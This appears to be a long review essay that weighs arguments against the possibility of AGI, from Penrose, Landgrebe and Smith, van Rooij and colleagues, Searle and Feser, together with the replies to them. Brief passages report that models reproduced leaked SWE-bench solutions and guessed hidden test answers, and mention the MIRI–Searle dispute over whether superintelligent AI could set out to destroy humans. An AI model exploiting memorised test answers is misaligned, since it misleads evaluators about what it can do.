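*A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (Wiest, 2025) presents the defenders' evidence. In Wiest's laboratory, rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took significantly longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane. Ma and Wang report that another group obtained broadly similar results in mice. The experiments suggest that anaesthetics act partly through microtubules, but not that the action has to be quantum. Microtubules also carry materials that neurons use to signal to one another, and an effect on this transport could explain the results.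 Wiest considers this explanation but thinks present evidence does not support it.

In other experiments, microtubules in solution passed on the energy of absorbed light over about 6.6 nanometres, and two anaesthetics reduced the distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres, according to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*. Ma and Wang think quantum coherence is the more natural explanation for this movement of energy. But 6.6 nanometres is about a quarter of the width of one microtubule, whereas the original theory needs a quantum state that spans thousands of neurons. Wiest also cites brain scans in which researchers reported signs of quantum entanglement in conscious people, though a critic has challenged that interpretation.

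*Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* finds no demonstration of quantum processing in the microtubules of a living animal. Microtubules do emit light cooperatively at room temperature, and a natural test is whether anaesthetics weaken this emission in proportion to the dose. In October 2026, *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* still listed that weakening as a prediction.

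Even if all these experiments succeeded, they would show only that neurons use quantum states, which a computer could in principle simulate. None of them tests the theory's claim that collapse is non-computable, which is the part that would limit AI.

### Naturalism, at the price of new physics

Penrose is a naturalist but not a computationalist. He recalls being a "rationalistic atheistic anti-mystic" as a student in the 1950s, when a lecture course on Gödel's theorem turned him away from the computational view. In a 2024 talk, FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, he still argued that consciousness goes beyond computable physics.

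Penrose's position requires what he calls "a radical upheaval in the very basis of physical theory", and he admitted in 1996 that nobody had yet discovered the theory he needed. He compares the change to Einstein's general relativity, which overturned Newton's account of gravity while making almost the same predictions in most situations. As that case shows, physicists can overlook something fundamental for a long time. But Einstein had a theory from which astronomers could derive new predictions, whereas Penrose expects a non-computable theory largely because of the argument from Gödel. Chalmers sees little reason apart from that argument to accept that physics is non-computable, although Penrose says he has other motives for his physical proposals.

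*Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (Smith, Smith and Stocks, 2025) goes further than Penrose. It rejects both the computational theory of mind and the wider attempt to explain the mind by physical mechanisms, and concludes that mental phenomena are in a class of their own. Its case rests partly on the failures of AI systems. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but went wrong after four or five moves in a simpler puzzle about crossing a river. The tests exposed weaknesses in the models of early 2025, but they are poor evidence of a limit on computation, because a short conventional program can solve either puzzle.

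### What AI proofs show

The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Neither this proof nor any other by an AI refutes Lucas or Penrose. A Lean proof is a proof in a formal system, so the Riemann hypothesis was always provable in that system. If the system is consistent, it still cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.

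The proofs do count against the broader idea that mathematicians need non-computable insight to make discoveries. In 1996 Penrose did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could manage "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue", and he expected that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a machine without genuine understanding. Language models now hold such conversations every day. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, adds that they can discuss Gödel's theorem, and themselves, better than most people, although nobody had to build in a special capacity for self-reference. Aaronson thinks Penrose was wrong about AI but might, for all anyone knows, be right that consciousness depends on exotic physics.

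A defender of Penrose could answer that the machines find proofs without understanding them. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that people cannot yet follow the Riemann proof either. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof has to give people insight. That is a reasonable standard for what mathematicians should value, but it implies that a machine could settle every open question in mathematics without proving anything.

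A better defence is that the models learned from centuries of human mathematics, so they may have borrowed insight that only people could have produced. Penrose similarly argued that if a computer had a stored list of correct answers, whoever compiled the list would have needed to understand the questions. But no one had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to store in the models. If non-computable insight went into the mathematics they learned from, computation still took it further than people had.

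## The argument that human intelligence cannot be modelled or learned from data

Penrose's argument depends on a law of physics that nobody has found. Two newer arguments need neither new physics nor a non-physical mind, and their conclusion is almost as discouraging. They try to show that the search for a human-level program is hopeless. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) argues that nobody can ever obtain an adequate mathematical model of human intelligence. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that no machine could learn to behave like a person from examples in a realistic time.

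### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith first made their case in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which reached a second edition in 2025. They describe themselves as strict materialists. They begin by arguing that computers run algorithms, and that algorithms implement mathematical models. A computer can therefore reproduce a system's behaviour only if somebody has an adequate model of that system, however fast the hardware is.

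Explicit equations capture the behaviour of some systems, such as a pendulum, but Landgrebe and Smith argue that such equations cannot capture complex systems. A complex system, as they define it, constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings and never settles into equilibrium. Its parts depend on one another, and the range of states it can be in changes as it evolves. A person living among other people is such a system. Scientists can model parts of it roughly and for limited purposes, but Landgrebe and Smith think intelligence depends on the working of the whole. They point out that disturbing only part of the system, as a psychoactive drug does, can badly disrupt a person's thinking.

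### A gamble that most players lose

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, one die thrown 10,000 times and 10,000 dice thrown once will both average about 3.5.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of the opposite from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is equally likely to grow by half or to shrink by 40 per cent, so it is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average growth factor is

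(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

which is a gain of 5 per cent a round. But over a long game, a typical player has about as many bad rounds as good ones. One of each multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and spread over two rounds that is

√0.9 ≈ 0.949

or a loss of about 5 per cent a round.

Both figures are correct. If four players each start with $100 and together get every possible result of two rounds, they end with $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, although three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average over a very large group would be about $13,000, while the typical player would have 52 cents. A few players with enormous winnings pull the average up, so it is a poor guide to what will happen to any one person.

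### From the gamble to machine learning

Developers train a model by adjusting it until its average error on past examples is low, then use that average to estimate how often it will go wrong once deployed. The estimate is reliable if past and future cases come from the same distribution, meaning the same situations occur with the same odds. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the future will always contain situations missing from the training data. They conclude that good performance in training can't guarantee good performance later, and that nobody can ever collect an adequate sample of human intelligence.

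This is the problem of distribution shift, which LeCun and others regard as a reason to look for better methods. Landgrebe and Smith treat it as a permanent barrier, but the gamble doesn't support that conclusion. A player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the rule that produces it never changes, so anyone who recorded a few hundred rounds could learn the two multipliers and their odds, then calculate both the average and the typical result.

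Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example does not carry over to real complex systems because, they say, those systems lack regular, recurring patterns. This is different from claiming that the systems are non-ergodic, and much more doubtful. Human life is full of recurring patterns, including grammar, gravity, the layout of kitchens and the way people behave in queues. New situations keep turning up, but most combine familiar things in an unfamiliar way.

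### Two replies from theory

In 1989 mathematicians proved the universal approximation theorem, which establishes that a neural network with a single, large enough layer of intermediate units can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as desired. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, from situations to responses, then some neural network can approximate it equally well.

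Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorem does not show that training would find that network. They also object that it covers only a fixed function over a bounded range, whereas life is open-ended and the right response keeps changing. This objection is weaker because, although the right response does depend on what has happened so far, a function can take that history as part of its input. Language models do this when they read a whole conversation before replying.

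The other reply concerns the physical Church–Turing principle and the claim that a computer could simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is only a conjecture, and that even if it is true, a simulation would need the equations and the starting state of every particle in the brain, which nobody could measure. They do not claim that a complex system would be uncomputable "once known". They dispute our ability to get the model, so Penrose's argument does not support their case.

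They also say that an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one possible course of events and would not predict an open environment. Such a simulation would still be enough for AGI, since the person whose brain it copies can't predict her environment either.

### The attack on benchmarks

Many people think the models' test scores already refute Landgrebe and Smith, who reply that the tests are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real programming problems from open-source projects. A solution counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. The best systems scored nearly 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset that became a standard measure of programming ability.

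In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. According to Landgrebe and Smith, OpenAI staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve. The staff found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent), and some of the tests rejected working solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions, which strongly suggests that those solutions were in their training data.

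Leaked solutions make a model look better than it is, while tests that reject correct work make it look worse. OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with, so flawed problems are probably less common in the whole set.

A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, draws on private code to prevent leaks. Leading models scored about 23 per cent when it appeared, compared with more than 70 per cent for comparable models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith admit that some of the gap is due to the new problems being longer and harder. Their better evidence of leaks comes from multiple-choice tests. Researchers hid one of the wrong answers, and some commercial models could guess what it was, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before.

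Landgrebe and Smith concede that none of this proves their thesis that no machine will ever achieve AGI, since a faulty test of particular machines cannot establish a claim about all machines. But they predict that tests built from unseen material will show that machines cannot handle anything absent from their training. The AI proofs of open problems in 2026 already count against this prediction, because nobody had a solution that could have leaked into the training data.

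### Whether a machine needs a model of the brain

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, responds to the 2022 book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He says the book assumes that the only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. He replies that copying the brain is one possible route to AI, but not its goal. Two systems can produce the same results in different ways, as two programs can sort the same list by different methods. People also differ widely in intelligence, so a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range.

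Useful models leave things out. A balloonist needs to know the temperature and pressure of the air in the balloon, and a list of every atom's position would only get in the way. Rapaport also points out that the book's own examples of systems that cannot be fully analysed mathematically include steam engines and computers, which engineers build successfully.

Rapaport thinks the book shifts between two meanings of "cannot": that nobody currently knows a method for modelling complex systems, and that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the second. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and cite Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another will stop. But Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program existed, and Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. He compares their argument to proving that nobody can reach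 the Moon because no ladder is long enough. Landgrebe and Smith rely on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for their claim that mathematicians will never make the necessary breakthrough. A textbook on complex systems that they cite takes the opposite view, calling such systems "algorithmic".

A learned model can also be useful when it cannot predict exact outcomes. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, argues that these models get their power from treating as random whatever is too complex to work out. He considers a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short secret key into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin flips. He proves that if an efficient model predicts these strings at least as well as pure guessing does, it must be almost identical to pure guessing. Such a model misses the hidden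 cause but gives the best odds it can, much as a doctor does when she tells a patient that a treatment works seven times out of ten. However, Fortnow's generator never changes, so his theorem does not cover distribution shift.

In a passage of their book quoted by Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that it was impossible "to even begin to collect" the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT later the same year. By 2023 Rapaport thought it arguably did respond appropriately, though without understanding what it wrote. The book calls mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, so Landgrebe and Smith now have to say what mastery requires beyond holding a good conversation.

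### Whether the argument also rules out people

Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic events "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. But evolution and a long childhood have prepared the brain. All that preparation comes from a limited past, and the future may differ from it. When doctors first treated Covid-19 in early 2020, nobody could guarantee that their training would help. They applied what they knew about other viruses, made mistakes and revised their treatments.

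If the lack of a guarantee made intelligence impossible, people wouldn't be intelligent either. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a computer has to run a mathematical model and a brain doesn't. But as materialists, they must think the brain copes because of how its parts are organized, and they would need to show that no program could be organized to cope as well. Our inability to write down a model of the brain doesn't show this, since evolution produced brains without one.

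A machine can also perform very well without a guarantee that it will. Suppose that one situation in a hundred is unlike anything in the machine's training, and that it fails in half of those. If it handles everything else correctly, it will succeed 99.5 per cent of the time. According to the 2022 book, self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof can provide. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't meet that standard. He would prefer whichever driver has fewer serious accidents, even if the machine sometimes crashes in ways that no person would.

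Distribution shift is still a real weakness of present systems, but that doesn't show that nobody can build machines that cope with it.

### Dreyfus and bodily know-how

At the end of their paper, Landgrebe and Smith discuss practical intelligence, the skill that guides most of what people do without thinking about it. They believe machines can never acquire it because nobody could supply suitable training data.

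The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an earlier version of this argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers at the time were trying to write down knowledge as facts and rules. Dreyfus argued that people rely on bodily skills and a sense of what matters, most of which they could never put into words. A cyclist, for example, can't list the rules for staying upright. A program with a list of rules would need more rules for choosing which to apply, and so on without end.

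Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day, which never acquired common sense from handwritten rules. But neural networks later learned many skills that nobody had written down as rules. AlphaZero, for example, learned to judge chess positions by playing. The computer still followed exact instructions for adjusting its network, but its skill came from practice. The evidence therefore supports Dreyfus's account of expertise better than his conclusion about computers.

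Physical skills have been harder for machines, though Kapoor and colleagues describe self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Cameras and touch sensors can record much of what a body does and feels, and a robot can produce more data by trying things out. Such data are expensive to collect, but there is no obvious reason why they can't be obtained.

### Learning from perfect data

Van Rooij and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that thinking is a kind of computation. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to train a machine to behave like a person. She has perfect data, with no errors or bias, and can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. They call her problem AI-by-Learning. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of situations paired with human behaviour, and she must find a program A, within a given size limit, for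 which

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn from D, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in s. The description of s has length n, and ε(n) is a small margin that must not shrink faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n².

Dr Ingenia's machine has to do only slightly better than chance. If 4 out of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like in each situation, a machine that chose at random would be right 4 per cent of the time. With n at 100 and a margin of 1/n², hers needs to be right only 4.01 per cent of the time. She also doesn't have to succeed every time she tries to build it, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

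Van Rooij and colleagues' Ingenia theorem states that this problem is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³. If the best method takes 2^n steps, adding one to n doubles the work. At a billion steps a second and with n at 100, n² steps take a hundred-thousandth of a second, while 2^n steps take about 40 trillion years. Results of this kind depend on assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) describes as widely believed but unproven.

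### How the proof works

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a small, fast program can predict every label, or no program of that size can do noticeably better than a coin. The puzzle is to say which. The two cases could hardly be more different, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues then reason as follows:

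1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each input as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
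5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human only until somebody tests it rigorously. They apply this to single abilities, such as language and reasoning, as well as to the whole mind.

### What the proof leaves out

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in step 2. D starts as the distribution of human behaviour, but the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones unrelated to people. A method that learned human behaviour quickly might fail on those examples, and then there would be no contradiction. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn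 every distribution of this kind, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't show that fast methods can't learn human behaviour.

If the proof worked, it would also rule out tasks that machines can do. Guerzhoy points out that one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, without changing the mathematics. Yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs more than a decade ago. Guerzhoy's second example, deciding whether an image is darker or lighter than a certain average, also meets the possible objection that ImageNet is one fixed task, while intractability concerns what happens as tasks grow. This second task is easy to learn for images of any size, but the proof would imply that it is intractable too.

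A problem can be hard in general but easy in particular cases. Finding the shortest route through many cities is hard in general, but it is easy if the cities all lie along one road. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language. To repair the proof, somebody would have to describe that structure precisely and show that human behaviour is still too hard to learn.

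A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in leanings that make a learner better at some tasks than others. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet treat a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears in a picture. This suits photographs, because a cat can appear anywhere in the frame. Guerzhoy presents inductive biases as an obstacle to any future proof, not as the error in this one, and accepts that researchers may never find the right ones for AGI.

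A possible defence of the theorem is that some human behaviour is unpredictable. People can encrypt messages by hand, for instance, and no learner could predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy replies that hiding the key from the learner makes the task unnatural. The task also has little to do with intelligence, since a machine that can't predict a person's coded message may still be able to write its own.

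In their later paper *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest (2026) repeat that the theorem has been shown and do not mention Guerzhoy's objection. They write that the Sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They accept that AI systems may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks", but the proof does not distinguish such tasks from the rest of human behaviour, so it cannot explain why machines should succeed at these tasks and fail at the rest.

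Language models are also evidence against van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low bar. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 words, 50 of which could sensibly come next in a sentence. A random guess would be acceptable 0.1 per cent of the time, while a good language model nearly always picks an acceptable word. Writing is only part of what people do, but van Rooij and colleagues say that their result covers language on its own. They also say that machines will be wrong in "exponentially many situations". That could be true even of a machine that passed their test, because the test measures average performance over the situations in D, and the mistakes could all be in very rare ones.

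AGI does not have to behave like a person, either. AlphaZero often chose chess moves that experts found strange. A test that measured how closely it played like a human would have counted those moves as errors, even though they won games.

Guerzhoy also argues from evolution that if no physical process could produce beings with human-level language in a feasible time, then either P = NP or our appearance was an extremely unlikely accident. This doesn't directly refute the theorem, since evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour, but it does count against the broader conclusion that nobody could make a human-level mind in practice. Children are a closer comparison because they learn largely from examples of how people behave. Evolution has prepared their brains for the task, but that preparation is an inductive bias, and engineers can also look for useful inductive biases.

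Some abilities may still be hard to learn from behaviour. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, suggest that AI's abilities are uneven because some brain functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. Their examples include lifelong learning, common sense and metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. They think large collections of brain recordings could help teach machines these abilities, but nobody has yet assembled the collections they have in mind.

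## The claim that understanding, insight and creativity are beyond any mechanism

Mineault and colleagues hope that brain recordings could teach machines what behaviour alone does not. Others think machines would still lack some human abilities, however good the recordings were, and usually mention understanding, the grasp of abstract concepts, insight or creativity. They disagree about much else. One thinks that an immaterial intellect is at work, and another that a computer could certainly have these abilities if somebody knew what program to write.

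### Understanding and the Chinese Room

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. A reader can infer, without being told, that he didn't eat it. Schank's program could give the same answer by using a stored "script" of what happens in restaurants, and some researchers said that such programs literally understood the stories. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) set out to show that no program could understand anything just by running.

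He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are sending in stories and questions. In time his answers become "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in three steps, roughly as follows:

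1. If strong AI is true, some program would give an understanding of Chinese to any system that ran it.
2. I could run that program and still not understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle used the term "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He argued that this view fails because programs have only syntax, rules about the shapes of symbols, and lack semantics, what the symbols mean.

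According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system understands. Searle answered that he could memorize the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. The philosopher David Cole objects that the answers wouldn't be Searle's. If somebody outside asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the reply won't be about Searle, because his height and his breakfast play no part in producing it. If running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to somebody other than Searle, so his failure to understand Chinese is no evidence that nothing there understands it. Cole's argument gives no positive reason, however, to think that anything does.

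The robot reply gives the computer a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have some connection with the things they stand for. Searle answered that if he did the computer's work by hand, the camera's signals would reach him as more meaningless symbols. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought Searle was generalizing too quickly. Fodor argued that a man shuffling paper may be the wrong kind of link between a symbol and the world, but it doesn't follow that every kind is wrong.

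In the brain simulator reply, the program copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the neurons with water pipes and had the man open and close the valves. He thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. But his answer rests on a feeling that plumbing can't understand, and brain cells would seem just as incapable of it to someone who walked around among them. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, described a gradual version in which surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. Pylyshyn suggested that, on Searle's view, you would keep talking as you do now but at some point stop meaning anything by it, and it is hard to say which replacement would make the difference.

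### What the room can do

Searle accepted that a machine could think, and denied only that running a program is enough to make it think. He counted humans as thinking machines, writing, "We are precisely such machines." He believed that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too, and that other chemistry might also produce thought.

The room also answers as well as a native speaker, because Searle stipulated that it does. His argument therefore cannot show that a computer will fail at any task that consists of giving good answers. He once drew a practical conclusion from it in a 2014 review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, quotes him in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) as writing that superintelligent computers could not set out to destroy us, because "the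 machinery has no beliefs, desires, and motivations". MIRI replied that Bostrom's argument doesn't require real desires. A chess program, for example, will capture its opponent's queen even if it wants nothing in Searle's sense.

Evolution poses a problem for the view that understanding explains human success but cannot be detected in behaviour. Natural selection could not have favoured an ancestor who understood over one who behaved identically without understanding, because predators and mates would have treated them alike. If understanding did help our ancestors survive, it must have changed what they did, so researchers could test machines for its absence.

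### Feser on universal concepts

Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. In Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, he says that skill in mathematics or language follows from intelligence but isn't its essence. Similarly, water is clear and liquid at room temperature because it is H₂O, but those features aren't its essence, and heavy water has them too.

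Feser argues more fully in his book *Immortal Souls* from universals, general concepts such as triangularity. Every drawn triangle has a particular size and slightly crooked sides, whereas the concept is exact and covers all triangles. Since physical things are always particular and never quite exact, Feser concludes that no physical thing could be the concept, and that the intellect that grasps it is immaterial.

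Feser also uses the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of "quus", an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. A calculator that had only handled smaller numbers would have behaved identically whichever operation it was performing. Its wiring doesn't settle which operation that was either, because a machine can be faulty, and what counts as a fault depends on what its designer meant it to do. Feser argues that people do mean addition, so their thinking must involve something more than physical facts.

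A naturalist could answer that the printed word "triangle" is a particular thing in a particular typeface, yet it applies to every triangle because of how people use it. Feser would say that the word gets its meaning from their minds. Philosophers still dispute whether anything physical can have meaning of its own. Kripke's example may also prove too much, because he used quus to raise the same doubt about people, who have also only ever added a limited range of numbers.

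A calculator gets its sums right whether or not a mechanism can understand arithmetic. Feser says that programs make mistakes because the link between the shapes of words and their meanings is imperfect, but he accepts that more data or better algorithms may correct such errors. He would call the result "a more convincing simulation", and compares it to stage magic, where better tricks never become real magic. The comparison doesn't hold for mathematical proofs, because a simulated mathematician's proof is still a proof.

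### The claim that machines are already there

In February 2026 *Nature* published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy and linguistics to computer science. They argued that language models already have human-level general intelligence. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three ascending tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation; expert work, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discovery. They credited the leading models with the first two and thought it unfair to insist on the third, which few people reach. In a March 2025 test, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

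Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their central argument, that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. They also replied briefly to many objections. They answered the objection that models have no bodies by pointing out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. They answered the objection that models act only when prompted by arguing that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even though it spoke only when asked a question.

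Feser thinks their definition of intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, is too broad. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't prove that he has found gold, even if he has, because pyrite would also fit the definition. Similarly, a definition based on tasks lets a simulation of intelligence pass for the real thing. This is a fair reply to the claim that models are intelligent in Feser's sense. But if AGI is defined by performance, a simulation that can do the tasks is AGI.

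The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected, in a comment at Daily Nous, that a large enough look-up table could hold a conversation without any intelligence. The table would need an entry for everything anyone might say. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^470 possible sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin says the size is irrelevant, and he is right that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. But a machine that fits in a building can't store such a table. It has to use patterns in language and in the world, which looks much more like thinking.

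Maudlin's other argument is better. Developers trained language models on human writing, so sounding human is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a stranger. Similarly, a shopper can recognize fruit at a glance, but she should look harder if she knows that the shop also sells plastic fruit. However, she could also bite the fruit, and a program that works or a proof that survives checking is similarly direct evidence of a model's intelligence.

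*Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the question that Chen and his co-authors asked more than their argument, and objects that they shift from general intelligence to AGI. Their treatment of learning has a more practical weakness. They write that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. This is true once the skill is learned, but the speed of learning matters to an employer whose business changes every year, which is the kind of case the critics of current methods had in mind.

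### "It's just predicting the next word"

People often dismiss language models as "just" predicting the next token, or "just" machines. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) object that such statements seldom identify what the models lack. By the same reasoning, people would be "just next-child producers", since evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. But a simple goal can produce a complicated creature, because many abilities help to achieve it. Predicting the next line of a proof, for example, is easier for someone who can follow the proof.

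Hussain and colleagues add that the description is out of date, because developers also train models with human feedback and on problems with checkable answers. They do not claim to have shown that models think. They also exempt arguments from critics like Searle, who specify what is missing. "Just" might be accurate if a model had merely memorized its answers, but a critic would have to show that, and people also rely on memory for much of their reasoning.

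### Insight and the best explanation

A plumber who finds a damp patch on a ceiling might think of a cracked tile, a leaking bath or a burst pipe, and usually checks the right one first. Reasoning from something puzzling to an idea that would account for it is called abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Deduction, by contrast, derives what must follow from what we already accept, and induction generalizes from past cases.

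Part of it is easy to automate. Bayes's rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some evidence E has come in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has either flu, with probability 0.9, or pneumonia, with probability 0.1. An X-ray then shows a shadow that appears in 80 per cent of pneumonia cases and 5 per cent of flu cases. By Bayes' rule, the probability of pneumonia rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64 per cent. But if the patient has a disease the doctor never considered, its starting probability in her calculation is zero, and it stays at zero whatever the X-ray shows. Somebody has to think of a hypothesis before the rule can raise its probability.

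Fodor, who helped create the computational theory of mind, came to believe that abduction, or inference to the best explanation, marked its limit. A step in a program, as he understood it, depends only on the symbols it is working on. But the quality of an explanation depends on everything else a person believes, and any of those beliefs might turn out to matter. Astronomers have learned about ancient solar storms from tree rings, for example. Checking every combination of beliefs is hopeless, since even 1,000 beliefs form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. People go more or less straight to what is relevant, and Fodor thought nobody had any idea how.

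The computer scientist Erik Larson updated the argument in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Early AI relied on deduction and machine learning relies on induction, and Larson argues that no amount of either can produce abduction. The myth in his title is that AGI is inevitable. He argues that nobody knows how to get there, but does not claim to prove it impossible.

Language models have weakened Fodor's premise. When a model reads 1,000 tokens, each of its layers can compare every token with all the earlier ones, making about half a million comparisons. Every step is simple and local, but the result can depend on the whole text. That doesn't guarantee the model will pick out what matters. Still, AI systems found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in 2026, and working back from a program's odd behaviour to the mistake that causes it is abduction. Fodor and Larson can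 reply that this is one field, and that no known procedure does abduction in general. But doctors miss rare diseases and detectives arrest the wrong people, so a machine would not need a perfect general procedure to match us.

### Deutsch on creativity

David Deutsch, the physicist who restated the Church–Turing principle, wrote in a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School's website that research on AGI had made no progress in sixty years. He also wrote that "AGI must be possible", because a universal computer can emulate anything physical, including a brain. In a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he rejects both the view that AGI is impossible and the view that it is imminent.

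David Deutsch thinks AGI research lacks an understanding of creativity. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticizing their guesses. Programmers improved chess programs by confining them ever more narrowly to moves that might win. A true AGI, by contrast, could try for the most interesting game or refuse to play. No fixed test could define success for such a program, so Deutsch concludes that developers will have to give up training towards a testable objective. That would rule out almost everything the industry does now as a route to AGI, and The Spectator Australia quotes him as saying that existing language models are not the way to get there.

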